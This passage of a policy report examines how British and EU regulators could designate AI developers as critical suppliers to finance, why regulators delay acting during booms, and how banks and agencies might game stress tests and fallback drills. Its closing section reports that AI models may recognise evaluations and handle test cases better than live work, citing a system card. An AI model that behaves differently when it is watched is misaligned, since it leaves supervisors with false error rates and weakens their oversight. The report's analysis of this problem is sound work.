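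The regulators can demand information, appoint investigators and order the supplier to do or stop doing something. A supplier that obeys an order meant to protect financial stability is generally immune from claims for damages. This would matter if the regulators told a developer to switch off a faulty model and the developer's customers lost money as a result.

As a last resort, the regulators can ban a supplier from serving financial firms, but only if the ban would not threaten financial stability. This makes a ban hardest to use against the suppliers that banks depend on most.

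### The European list

In the EU, three financial supervisory authorities choose critical technology suppliers under DORA, the law that also created the register of suppliers. They consider how badly a large failure would affect financial services, how important the supplier's customers are, whether those customers use the supplier for critical functions, and how hard the supplier would be to replace. British law doesn't mention ease of replacement, although British regulators may consider it.

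The first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies. They included the cloud arms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as well as IBM, SAP, Bloomberg and the telecoms company Orange, but no specialist model developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral. The authorities must update the list every year.

A supplier can ask to join the EU list, whereas British law has no such option. EU financial firms may use a critical supplier from outside the EU only if the supplier sets up an EU subsidiary within a year of designation. Britain requires only a UK address where the regulators can send legal documents.

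### Systemic banks and systemic models

Bank regulators use a formula to decide which banks matter most to the world economy. The Basel Committee, which sets international bank rules, scores each large bank in five equally weighted categories: size, links to other financial firms, how hard its services would be to replace, complexity, and activity across borders. The score is

$$\text{score} = 10{,}000 \times \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} s_k$$

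where $s_k$ is the bank's share of the total for all the banks in the sample in category $k$. Suppose a bank's shares are 3%, 2%, 4%, 1% and 2%. The average is 2.4%, so it scores 240. Any score of 130 or more makes a bank systemically important, and a score of 240 means extra capital worth 1.5% of its risk-weighted assets. If those assets come to £500 billion, the bank needs another £7.5 billion. Mehta's proposed rules for systemically important AI developers borrow the category but not this formula.

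The EU's AI Act, by contrast, puts models in its systemic-risk class mainly because of their capabilities rather than their uses, as Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues explain in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). The European Commission can also add a model after considering other criteria, including how many businesses use it, though a business can use a model without depending on it.

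The developer of a model in this class has to test it, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it from attackers. The Act doesn't require the developer to keep the service running for customers or help them switch to a rival.

| Regime | What brings a company or model into it | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| UK critical third parties | A failure could threaten the UK financial system | Resilience rules and direct oversight |
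| DORA | Financial firms depend heavily on the supplier and would struggle to replace it | Oversight by a European authority |
| Systemically important banks | A score based on size, links and other measures | More capital |
| AI Act's systemic-risk class | Mainly the model's capabilities or training computation | Testing and safety duties |

An old, cheap model that runs payments at twenty banks could make its developer a critical third party, even if the model is not in the AI Act's class of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk.

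### Would a model developer meet the British tests?

OpenAI would probably qualify based on its number of users, since 76% of financial firms in the Cambridge survey used its models. But that survey was global, and the British regulators would want to know which British firms use a model and would give more weight to the systemically important ones.

It is harder to show that the services are essential. Wraight reports that outside suppliers provide more than half of the AI systems that British financial firms rate as highly material. But an AI system can be vital to one bank without mattering to the financial system as a whole, and the regulators make their own assessment.

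Suppose 60 firms use a model to draft letters, and five large banks use it to screen payments for fraud. If the model fails for a day, the 60 firms send some letters late, but the five banks may miss the Financial Policy Committee's end-of-day limit for payments. The banks' use of the model could justify designating its supplier as critical, even though the letter drafting could not. Uses like the banks' may still be too rare for designation, since the committee judged in April 2026 that firms were not yet using advanced AI in ways that posed a systemic risk.

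The model would be harder to replace if many banks had to switch at once, because rival suppliers may not have the capacity to serve them all, as with the benefits agencies that shared a backup supplier.

The regulators also consider whether a supplier has direct access to firms' data and other assets. An AI agent that can log in to a bank's systems could give an attacker access to them. Its developer might therefore qualify as a critical supplier even if every bank could replace the agent quickly.

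A developer whose model mostly helps with office work would therefore probably not qualify today, but a developer would probably qualify if several large banks needed its model to process payments.

### When banks reach the model through a cloud company

Many firms don't buy a model from its developer. They rent it through a cloud company, which may already be a critical third party.

| How the bank gets the model | What British regulators can do without designating anyone else |
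|---|---|
| From a designated cloud company whose own group makes the model | Oversee the cloud company and demand information from the rest of its group |
| From a designated cloud company that offers an independent developer's model | Make the cloud company manage its reliance on the developer |
| From an undesignated software vendor | Supervise how the bank manages the risk |
| Directly from an undesignated developer | Supervise how the bank manages the risk |

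In the second case, the regulators could treat the developer as an essential subcontractor. The cloud company would then have to vet the developer, monitor it at least once a year and take reasonable steps to make sure the developer gives the regulators any information they need. The Bank of England suggests testing what would happen if such a subcontractor became insolvent.

These duties apply only if the developer is essential to a service that the regulators consider systemic. The regulators might decide that a cloud company's data storage is systemic but its AI models are not. They could still request information from the cloud company about the models if rapid adoption might make them systemic. But they couldn't give the developer orders, and a developer with a very popular model might refuse the cloud company's terms.

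Banks that use a model through a cloud company have some protection if the developer's own website fails, because the cloud company may run a separate copy of the model. They have much less protection against a faulty update, which could reach every copy.

### The case for designation

An individual bank can't see how many others rely on the same model, and may be too small a customer to make the developer fix a weakness. Regulators who oversaw the developer directly could do both.

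In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee said the Treasury must designate the major AI and cloud providers, according to HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime* (2026). After the July designations the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, was more cautious, saying there "may come a time" to consider specific AI firms. The Mills Review, which the FCA commissioned, predicts that much of the critical infrastructure of financial services will run on AI by 2030. Sheldon Mills has also said Britain should review whether general-purpose models need regulating, according to Stanciuc's *A senior FCA official says Britain should weigh regulating AI models directly* (2026).

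The regime's cost looks modest compared with that of a serious failure. The Bank of England's *PS16/24* (2024) puts the regime's annual net benefit at £5 million to £62 million, and the cost of one major incident at the bank TSB in 2018 at £387.5 million. Twelve respondents to the regulators' consultation thought the cost estimates were too low, but none supplied an alternative figure. Nobody has made a separate estimate for model developers.

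### The case against

Oversight may be unnecessary if banks can switch quickly between models, since a developer that they could all replace within hours would probably fail the legal test. Regulators could check this by having many banks practise the switch on the same day. Rapid changes in market share are a weaker objection to designation. The Treasury might spend six months designating a developer that its customers were already leaving, but it can act faster or remove a designation later. Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties* describes the British process as more flexible than the EU's.

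Designation could also entrench the largest developers if banks took it as a sign of quality. Twelve respondents to the consultation raised this concern. The regulators forbid suppliers from presenting designation as an endorsement, and argue that compliance costs may offset any advantage. They offered no evidence for this, and small developers would find the costs harder to bear than large ones. Seven respondents asked whether suppliers might instead avoid financial customers to escape designation. The regulators considered this unlikely because the costs would be small for the kind of company they expect to oversee.

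Investors might also expect the government to rescue a company whose failure it had called a threat to the financial system. Systemically important banks raise the same problem, but they have to hold extra capital, which makes them less likely to need a rescue. Designated suppliers have no such requirement, although they must be able to show regulators that they are financially viable. Leaving a developer off the list wouldn't remove the pressure to rescue it, because the banks would depend on it just as much.

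Finally, OpenAI and Anthropic are American. Schwab and colleagues write that countries without a frontier developer have to govern models made by companies they "cannot license or tax". Britain can still designate foreign suppliers and enforce a ban through the British firms that buy from them. It may soon have broader powers. Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that in October 2026 the government proposed adding a clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Passing the clause wouldn't guarantee that a company, or its home government, would cooperate.

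Better data should help settle some of these arguments. New rules on reporting incidents and suppliers take effect for British financial firms on 18 March 2027, and regulators will use the reports to identify candidates for designation. They have also asked suppliers that consider themselves likely candidates for income figures, in a consultation on who should pay for oversight (Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026)).

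### Hospitals, benefits and electricity

The Treasury could not designate a developer just because every hospital relied on its model to book operations. However many patients might be harmed, the law requires a threat to the financial system. A health, welfare or energy regulator that wanted similar protection would need powers to:

- designate a supplier because its failure could seriously harm patients, claimants or electricity users
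- demand information from the supplier, its group and its important subcontractors
- require it to test its services with its customers and report serious incidents
- order it to fix a weakness, or to keep a service available while customers move elsewhere
- stop the organisations it regulates from using the supplier, once they have a safe alternative.

The regulators would also need a duty to coordinate, like the one the three financial regulators have, or they could give the same developer conflicting orders.

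The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would let regulators in sectors such as energy, health and water designate critical suppliers. But it doesn't cover welfare, and it mainly concerns failures of computer systems and attacks on them, so it might not apply to a developer that withdrew its model.

None of these powers would keep a bankrupt developer in business, so the benefits agency would still need people who could decide claims by hand. A more reliable model would give the agency less reason to keep them, so a welfare regulator would also need the power to order the agency to keep enough trained staff.

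## Would a regulator act on a bad result during a boom?

A regulator who found dangerous dependence on AI while the AI was working well would face strong pressure to do nothing. Bank regulators face similar pressure in credit booms, and before 2020 most of the main banking countries had never used the capital buffer designed for such booms. The remedy with the best record is to require protection in normal times, before anyone has to argue that a boom is dangerous. Regulators could require fallback capacity in the same way. Limits on AI adoption would cost much more, and no single body has the power to set them.

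### Why regulators wait

Financial authorities call this problem inaction bias. *Inaction in Macroprudential Supervision* (Schammo, 2019) describes it as the supposed tendency of macroprudential authorities to favour inaction when they consider using their powers. Banks and borrowers may feel the cost of higher capital requirements almost immediately, but if the requirements prevent a crisis, nobody can prove that one would otherwise have happened.

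Banks also have good reason to lobby, because tighter rules usually cut their profits. Investors had warned that limiting how much they could borrow against government bonds would make the bonds harder to trade. In July 2026, Stephen Blyth, a former trader who sits on the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, called this "a very effective lobbying argument" and said he would have made it himself in his old job (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). Regulators can also come to share an industry's views without any lobbying, and politicians facing an election may resist a policy that makes mortgages harder to get.

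It is also very hard to prove that a particular boom is unsound. Blyth told the same hearing that AI companies' share prices assumed very optimistic future earnings, but he couldn't say the boom was necessarily a bubble because the companies' current earnings were strong.

### The buffer that most countries never raised

All 28 members of the Basel Committee adopted the countercyclical buffer, but three-quarters of them had never raised it above zero before the pandemic, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Different Approaches to Implementing a Countercyclical Capital Buffer* (2020). About two-thirds of the other countries that adopted it had never raised it either.

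These figures don't prove bias, because some of those countries may not have had a dangerous boom. Arbatli-Saxegaard and Muneer (2020) also found, in *The countercyclical capital buffer*, that more countries were starting to use the buffer before the pandemic. But a regulator whose buffer was at zero when the pandemic came had nothing to release.

Raising the buffer late in a boom may also do little to slow lending. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia, lending is then so profitable that banks can meet the new requirement from their earnings, they often have spare capital already, and they get up to a year's notice.

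Britain keeps its countercyclical capital buffer above zero in normal times, so the regulator no longer has to declare a boom dangerous before banks build the buffer. The regulator set the normal rate at 1% in 2016 and raised it to 2% in 2019. Banks' total capital requirements need not rise, because the regulator can lower another requirement by the same amount. It can also release the buffer after a shock that starts outside finance, such as the pandemic.

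More and more countries have copied this approach, according to BIS's *Range of practices in implementing a positive cycle neutral countercyclical capital buffer*. The pandemic gave some evidence that it works. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) reports that cutting the buffer helped support lending, while banks were less willing to use buffers that regulators couldn't release.

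### The Bank of England's capital cut

On 2 December 2025 the Bank of England warned that AI companies' valuations were "particularly stretched". The same day, it lowered its benchmark for banks' Tier 1 capital from 14% to 13% of risk-weighted assets. This was the first reduction since the 2008 crisis, according to the BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk*.

The Bank of England gave three main reasons. Banks' assets had become less risky on average, some banks had become less important to the system, and new international rules due in 2027 would measure risk better. Actual requirements were already heading towards 13%. The Bank also weighed the damage from crises against the effect of capital on borrowing costs. It judged that 13% was towards the lower end of the range likely to maximise long-run growth.

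David Aikman and John Vickers, who both held senior posts at the Bank of England, see no compelling economic reason for the cut. In the podcast *The Bank of England's capital mistake* (Phillips, Aikman and Vickers, 2026), they argue that even 14% was too low because it assumed that regulators could wind up a large bank without a public rescue, which they doubt after the state-assisted rescue of Credit Suisse in 2023. They also think Brexit, the pandemic and weaker public finances have made a future crisis more costly. Banks, they add, may pay the freed capital, roughly £30 billion, to shareholders instead of lending it.

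The Bank of England reaffirmed its capital benchmark in July 2026. Its *Financial Stability in Focus* (2026) also concluded that capital had not materially constrained lending overall, so any gain to growth would probably come through cheaper borrowing. In November the Bank kept the benchmark at 13% while warning that risks from energy, government debt and AI financing could hit at the same time, according to Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026).

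The banks had just passed a severe stress test, so the cut is not clear evidence of inaction bias. But it does show that an independent committee still hears the government's case for growth. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, calls the capital review a key part of the finance minister's reforms. The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, told the Treasury Committee that memories of the crisis were "disappearing into rear-view mirrors" and that many banks still thought 13% was too high.

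### Why it would be harder to restrain AI

Higher capital requirements make lending slightly more expensive. But to slow dependence on AI, a regulator might have to tell organisations to use less of a tool that is helping them now.

Slow growth makes it politically difficult to act on a bad result. Bailey told the Treasury Committee that British growth has been around 1.5% a year for about 17 years, compared with around 2.5% before that. After 17 years, an economy growing at the faster rate would be about 18% larger than one growing at the slower rate. Bailey expects AI and robotics to drive the next wave of growth, and a minister who agreed would be reluctant to slow them down.

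Most of that weak period came before AI was widely used, so the figures are weak evidence about its effects. Bailey also warned that major technologies usually take longer to raise productivity than people expect. But spending on AI can raise output before productivity improves. The Bank said in November that the investment boom was supporting world growth while making the financial system more vulnerable, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

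Suppose a supervisor told the benefits agency in year 5 to increase its trained caseworkers from 125 back to the 250 it would need to decide every claim by hand. The extra staff would cost £6.25 million a year. The agency already decides 99% of claims on time, so claimants would see almost no improvement. If a serious outage happens once every ten years on average, a minister who spends two years in the job has about an 80% chance of leaving before one occurs.

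### Britain's dispute over "wait and see"

In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee accused Britain's financial regulators of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI. Regulators had told its inquiry that existing rules gave enough protection and that they dealt with AI problems as they occurred, according to Regulation Tomorrow. The committee wanted AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks. Its chair, Meg Hillier, said she did "not feel confident" that the financial system was ready for a major AI incident, according to Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs 'AI Stress Tests' for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026). The committee can't impose legal obligations, so it could only publicize its concerns and ask further questions.

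The Bank rejected the charge on 1 April. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, listed work going back to 2022, including surveys, guidance on models and meetings with firms. She agreed that stress tests were valuable but did not promise a separate one for AI. The Bank would instead use its analysis of AI scenarios to inform its existing stress tests. It was also working to add AI to its cyber and operational tests.

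Later that month, Anthropic's Mythos model showed a sudden advance in abilities that attackers could use. Bailey told the Treasury Committee in July that this was one of two main reasons risks to financial stability had increased since January. When an MP asked what the Bank had failed to foresee, he replied that the AI companies had been surprised too.

Both sides can find support in what happened. The Bank had been studying AI for years, and in April it judged that firms' use of advanced AI was not yet a systemic risk. Bailey's remark in July that AI agents trading for banks were still "more talk than actuality" fits that judgement. But the committee had asked for tests of market shocks, and the operational test the Bank has since planned for 2027 mainly concerns cyber incidents. In October, a test of wider turmoil from AI was still only an option.

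A slow loss of skill would produce no sudden event like the release of Mythos. Regulators might also give it low priority when they assign staff. At the July hearing an MP asked about a reduction in Bank staff working on climate change. Bailey replied that the Bank had to allocate resources according to relative risks, and that AI had risen up the list very rapidly.

### Which remedies could bind an authority?

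One remedy for inaction is to combine a rule with discretion, so that an indicator creates a presumption that the authority will act but officials make the final decision. Central Banking's *ESRB handbook calls on macro-prudential regulators to overcome 'inaction bias'* reports that European regulators were advised to rely more on concrete indicators for this purpose. The countercyclical buffer already works roughly this way, and its record suggests that an indicator alone is a weak remedy.

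Schammo describes a stricter version, proposed by the economist Charles Goodhart, in which the authority must either act or explain publicly why it hasn't when an indicator crosses its threshold. A minister might have to do the same if fewer services had a tested fallback. But officials can usually find a plausible reason to wait, and many European authorities that had to explain their buffer decisions still left the buffer at zero.

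An independent committee has less to fear from an election. It also needs clear responsibility, because bodies that share a task may each have less incentive to act if none of them would take the full blame for a crisis. The euro area has a partial safeguard, since the ECB can tighten some requirements when a national authority doesn't. Responsibility for AI would start out divided among health, welfare, energy and financial regulators, and nobody oversees adoption as a whole. A new committee could publish warnings about overall adoption, but without new powers it would depend on those regulators to act.

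Measures fixed in advance look more promising, because the authority doesn't have to win support for them during the boom. Parliament could require any essential service that adopts AI to keep a minimum number of trained people from the first day, and sector regulators could enforce the minimum. The benefits agency would still have all its caseworkers then, so it would only have to keep some of them. The law could also reserve some decisions, such as appeals, for people, which would protect their influence as well as their skills.

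A later government could still weaken these rules, particularly after years without a serious failure. It would be harder to do this unnoticed if lowering the minimum required a public vote in parliament.

### When waiting is the right choice

Waiting is sometimes sensible. Schammo draws on research about business investment, in which delay has value if the future is uncertain, the decision is hard to reverse and the decision-maker can choose when to act. Suppose the benefits agency could spend £20 million to preserve its skills for two years while researchers find out whether its dependence is dangerous. If it waits instead and the danger proves real, rebuilding the skills will cost £60 million. Waiting is therefore cheaper on average if the chance of danger is below one in three. If rebuilding would cost £200 million because too few experienced staff would remain to teach others, the chance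 would have to be below one in ten.

A bad stress test result can't settle the choice alone, because this calculation also needs a probability.

Restricting AI can also do irreversible harm. In the Norwegian colonoscopy trial, less experienced doctors found polyps more often with AI. If AI caused that increase, a hospital that withheld it from them to protect their skills would miss polyps in about 76 more patients per thousand. Limits on AI could also weaken banks' defences against cyberattacks. If those limits slowed growth, incomes would be lower and there would be less tax revenue for public services.

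Officials can't get some evidence by waiting, however. Schammo distinguishes uncertainty about the economy, which may shrink with time, from uncertainty about what a policy does, which shrinks only when somebody tries it. Officials won't learn how much practice caseworkers need to stay competent by watching more agencies adopt AI. They could find out by having staff at a few agencies practise at different rates and testing them each year, and could stop the trial if it proved too expensive. A limit on how much companies delegate to AI would be harder to try, because companies in the trial could lose customers to rivals outside it.

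## Would firms learn to pass the test without becoming safer?

Some firms probably would. A bank that knows exactly how its supervisor estimates losses can buy assets whose risk the supervisor underestimates, and so pass more easily while becoming riskier. Keeping the method secret makes this harder, but it also prevents banks and outsiders from correcting the supervisor's mistakes. The US Federal Reserve kept its equations secret for more than a decade, then published them in 2025. A fallback drill for AI is harder to cheat in one respect, because staff who practise for it gain the skill it measures. But an organisation can still rig a drill, and an AI system may recognise when it is being tested.

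### Fitting the books to the model

Suppose a supervisor's model predicts that a bank would lose 6% of its office loans and 9% of its factory loans in a recession, while the bank estimates 10% and 8% from its own records. If the supervisor publishes the model, the bank can see that it underestimates losses on office loans and make more of those loans.

| | Before the switch | After the switch |
|---|---|---|
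| Office loans | $10 billion | $15 billion |
| Factory loans | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| Losses in the supervisor's model | $1.50 billion | $1.35 billion |
| Losses by the bank's own estimate | $1.80 billion | $1.90 billion |

The bank's test result improves by $150 million, but it now expects to lose $100 million more in a real recession. If ten banks did the same, they would move $50 billion into the loans that the model gets most wrong.

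Secrecy has a drawback too, which the economists Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams analysed in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2023). In their theory, banks game the test if they know the model, but a bank that can't predict its result may turn down loans that would benefit society, for fear of failing. The supervisor can fix this by making the test easier, but they find that revealing something about the model can still be the better choice, for example when a shortage of capital would do little damage.

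A stress test's results may become predictable even if its model is secret. Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala compared the American results for 2013 and 2014 in *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* (2015). For banks that took part in both years, projected losses in one year were almost perfectly correlated with those in the other. Some correlation is expected, because a bank's loans change slowly and a big lender loses more than a small one every year. But losses under the different scenarios in the 2014 test were also closely correlated, so the extra scenarios added less information than they could have. Glasserman and Tangirala suggested making the scenarios more varied.

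### How the Federal Reserve came to publish its models

The Federal Reserve disclosed the workings of its test in stages, as its *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) recounts. In 2013 it explained how it designs scenarios. In 2019 it described the structure of its models and listed the main variables in each, but banks still couldn't accurately work out how a change in their business would affect their results.

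Stress test results have mattered more since 2020, when the Federal Reserve began using them to set each large bank's stress capital buffer. The buffer is the largest projected fall in the bank's capital ratio plus a year of planned dividends, with a minimum of 2.5%. If a bank's ratio is projected to fall from 12% to 9% and its planned dividends equal 0.5% of its risk-weighted assets, its buffer is 3.5%. For a bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets, that comes to $17.5 billion.

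On 23 December 2024 the Federal Reserve announced that it would invite comments on its stress-test models and scenarios. Banking groups still sued it that month. According to Hintze (2026), they blamed its opaque models for volatile outcomes. Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, later said the board had made its commitment "in an effort to avoid litigation" (Federal Reserve, 2025). The ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported that she was disappointed it had taken a lawsuit to make the board act.

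In October 2025 the Federal Reserve published documents on all 21 component models in its stress test, including their equations, coefficients and known limitations. It expected this to give banks more confidence that the test was fair and help them plan their capital, let academics and analysts suggest improvements, and help investors judge each bank's risks more accurately. Bowman also argued, on due process grounds, that regulators shouldn't set capital requirements out of the public's sight.

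The proposal also set a yearly timetable, described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Federal Reserve Capital Stress Testing* (2025). The Federal Reserve would publish draft scenarios by 15 October, allow at least 30 days for comments and settle the final version by 15 February. To fit this timetable, it would test banks' books as they stood on 30 September instead of 31 December. If the Federal Reserve withheld the draft scenarios until October, banks could not rearrange those books to suit them, though they could still adapt to the published models.

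The Federal Reserve Board approved the final stress test rules by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The rules closely follow the proposals, according to 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. The public can comment every year on the scenarios and on any material change to the models. From 2028, each bank's buffer will depend on the average of its two latest results. The Federal Reserve expects the changes to cut yearly swings in capital requirements by about half without materially changing their overall level.

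A halving is about what averaging alone would produce if results varied at random. If $x_t$ is this year's result, the average changes from one year to the next by

$$\frac{x_t + x_{t-1}}{2} - \frac{x_{t-1} + x_{t-2}}{2} = \frac{x_t - x_{t-2}}{2}$$

But averaging delays a steady trend without smoothing it. If a bank's result worsens by one percentage point every year, the average also worsens by a point a year but stays half a point behind. The Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) warns that capital requirements would lag when risk is building, which is when banks most need to add capital.

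### The dissenting governor

Michael Barr cast the vote against, having also opposed the proposals a year earlier. In his *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025), he predicted that banks would shift into assets whose risk the models underestimate, and would buy temporary loss protection that they couldn't maintain in a real crisis. He pointed out that the proposal contained an acknowledgment that gaming would increase but no estimate of its effect on capital.

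Barr also expected public comments to push capital requirements only downward, because banks have every reason to object when a model overestimates their losses and none to point out an underestimate. By his account, the models had already become more lenient. The new models for loans, trading and operational losses would have raised banks' projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by about one percentage point, or $115 billion. The Federal Reserve replied that a stricter model of banks' income would largely offset this. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the income model relies on the industry's own estimates, which banks would have a reason to inflate.

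He thought caution was especially important because the American test leaves out contagion. It projects each bank's losses without accounting for how trouble at several large banks at once would make things worse for all of them, and lenient estimates do nothing to offset that omission.

His most macroprudential worry was a "model monoculture". Banks that know the Federal Reserve's model might spend less on their own models and manage their business to suit the official one. They would then miss the same risks and crowd into the same favoured assets. Nagaraj and Lee proved a similar point about AI agents: adding more agents can't dilute a fault in the model they share. A secret model can be just as wrong, but banks that have to guess at it are less likely to copy its errors.

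Barr's fear that the models would become slow to change has some early support. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (Barr, 2026), he described the freeze on banks' buffers until 2027 as the stagnation he had warned about.

There is no good evidence yet on whether banks are gaming the test. The projected fall in their combined capital ratio shrank from 2.8 percentage points in 2024 to 1.6 in 2026, but the Levy Economics Institute attributes this to higher projected revenue, helped by higher long-term interest rates. Banks had also had the equations for only about eight months when the 2026 results came out. The institute sees a different weakness in the test, whose scenario always has interest rates falling in a recession. The more predictable the scenarios become, the more safely a bank can ignore a recession in which rates stay high when it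 prepares for the test.

### Staging a fallback drill

The benefits agency from the earlier examples could mislead a supervisor without lying. With 50 trained caseworkers, its backlog would reach the limit of 40,000 claims on day five of an outage. Suppose the supervisor asks for a one-day drill with ten caseworkers and lets the agency arrange it. The agency chooses its ten fastest people and a quiet day in August, when only 7,000 claims arrive. They decide 60 claims each, which scales up to 3,000 a day for all 50. At that rate the backlog would grow by 4,000 a day and reach the limit on day ten, so the agency appears to have twice as much time as it has.

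An organisation can also raise its score by changing which services are counted. If a ministry has tested fallbacks for 28 of its 40 essential services, its score is 70%. By reclassifying five of the untested services as inessential, it can raise the score to 80% without testing anything. British financial firms could do something similar, since they name their own important services.

Preparing for a drill can build the skill being tested. Caseworkers who spend a month deciding claims by hand get better at it, whereas a bank that moves its money to suit a loss model is no better at surviving a recession. Preparation is a problem for the supervisor only if caseworkers practise only the easy claims they expect to see, or if they prepare for a drill every March and lose the skill by December. A standard drill could also create a monoculture of its own. If one consultancy sold every agency the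 same plan for passing, all of them would share its flaws.

### What it would cost to prevent this

**Unannounced drills** show how a service would cope on an ordinary day, but they disrupt that service for the public. If the benefits agency switched off its AI for a day without warning, 8,000 claims would be left undecided. The AI can decide 15,000 claims a day, so it would need nearly two days to clear the backlog while keeping up with new claims. A hospital couldn't risk such a delay with urgent scans. Its doctors could read a batch of old scans instead, which would test their skill but not whether the wards could manage.

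A compromise is to announce a three-month period and let the supervisor choose the day. The Federal Reserve does something like this with banks' trading positions, which can change within hours. It has chosen the measurement date from a window between October and the start of March, and in 2025 it proposed widening that window. The supervisor could also draw the ten caseworkers' names by lot on the morning of the drill, which would take almost no effort.

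**Varied scenarios** stop an organisation from rehearsing a single failure. The supervisor might withdraw the AI one year and the AI and its backup together the next. But if the share of agencies that passed fell from 80% to 60%, nobody could tell whether the agencies had become weaker or the drill harder. Running a fixed scenario alongside a new one would solve this but require a second drill. Under the new American rules, banks with large trading books face two different market shocks each year, and the Federal Reserve counts the larger loss.

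Outside examiners could check which services an organisation had left off its list and whether the drill was realistic. If two examiners spent a week on each of 1,000 services every year, the work would take about 2,000 weeks, or roughly 45 full-time staff. The main difficulty would be finding them rather than paying their wages, because an examiner has to recognise a wrong decision on a benefit claim or a scan. The supervisor would therefore compete with the services for a shrinking pool of experienced people. It would also have to choose and pay the examiners itself, since an organisation that hired its own could pick lenient ones.

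The supervisor could publish what a drill covers, how it is scored and the results, but keep the test cases secret until the drill takes place. It could release the cases afterwards so that outsiders could check the scoring. It would have to write new cases every year, and the old ones might end up in AI models' training data, which would make them unreliable for testing AI. Publishing results for named services would also show attackers which ones had no working fallback, so the supervisor might wait until a service had fixed its weakness before publishing its result.

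Secrecy about how drills are judged is harder to defend when failure is expensive. If a failed drill forced the agency to hire 100 more caseworkers, at a cost of £5 million a year, the agency could reasonably demand to know how the supervisor had judged it, and might go to court as the banks did. It would also have more reason to stage its performance in the next drill.

Barr's alternative for banks would avoid much of this conflict. According to American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks*, he would make the stress tests nonbinding, raise minimum capital requirements and leave risks specific to one bank to supervisors' discretion. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the campaign group Better Markets, similarly wants supervisors to use the test to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions, not to set capital. For AI, parliament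 could set a public, enforceable minimum number of trained people for each service, and the supervisor could use surprise drills to look for other weaknesses. But an agency that faced no penalty might ignore the weaknesses revealed by the drills, so the supervisor would still need the power to order fixes.

### When the AI recognises the test

An AI model, unlike a mortgage, might behave better because a supervisor is watching. Invented test cases often look artificial, and a model that notices this may handle them differently from live work, whether or not it aims to deceive the tester. Developers look for signs that a model has noticed a test and publish what they find in its system card, a document that describes the model's abilities and safety test results. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was under evaluation, according to the model's system card, which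 Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his November 2026 commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*.

This matters when a supervisor tests how the AI itself behaves. Suppose the benefits agency's AI gets 20 of the supervisor's 1,000 invented claims wrong, but 70 of every 1,000 live claims. The supervisor would put the error rate at 2% when it is really 7%, and using more invented claims wouldn't help. The agency's daily check avoids the problem because staff redo 200 live claims chosen at random, and the AI can't tell which ones they will pick. But the check can reveal only errors that a person can recognise.

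An outage drill measures what people can do with the AI switched off, so that AI can't affect the result by recognising the test. Another AI could do so only if the agency used it to write or mark the drill, or counted a rival model as part of its fallback. A rival model that did well on invented claims might do worse in a real outage, which is another reason to try it on live claims first.
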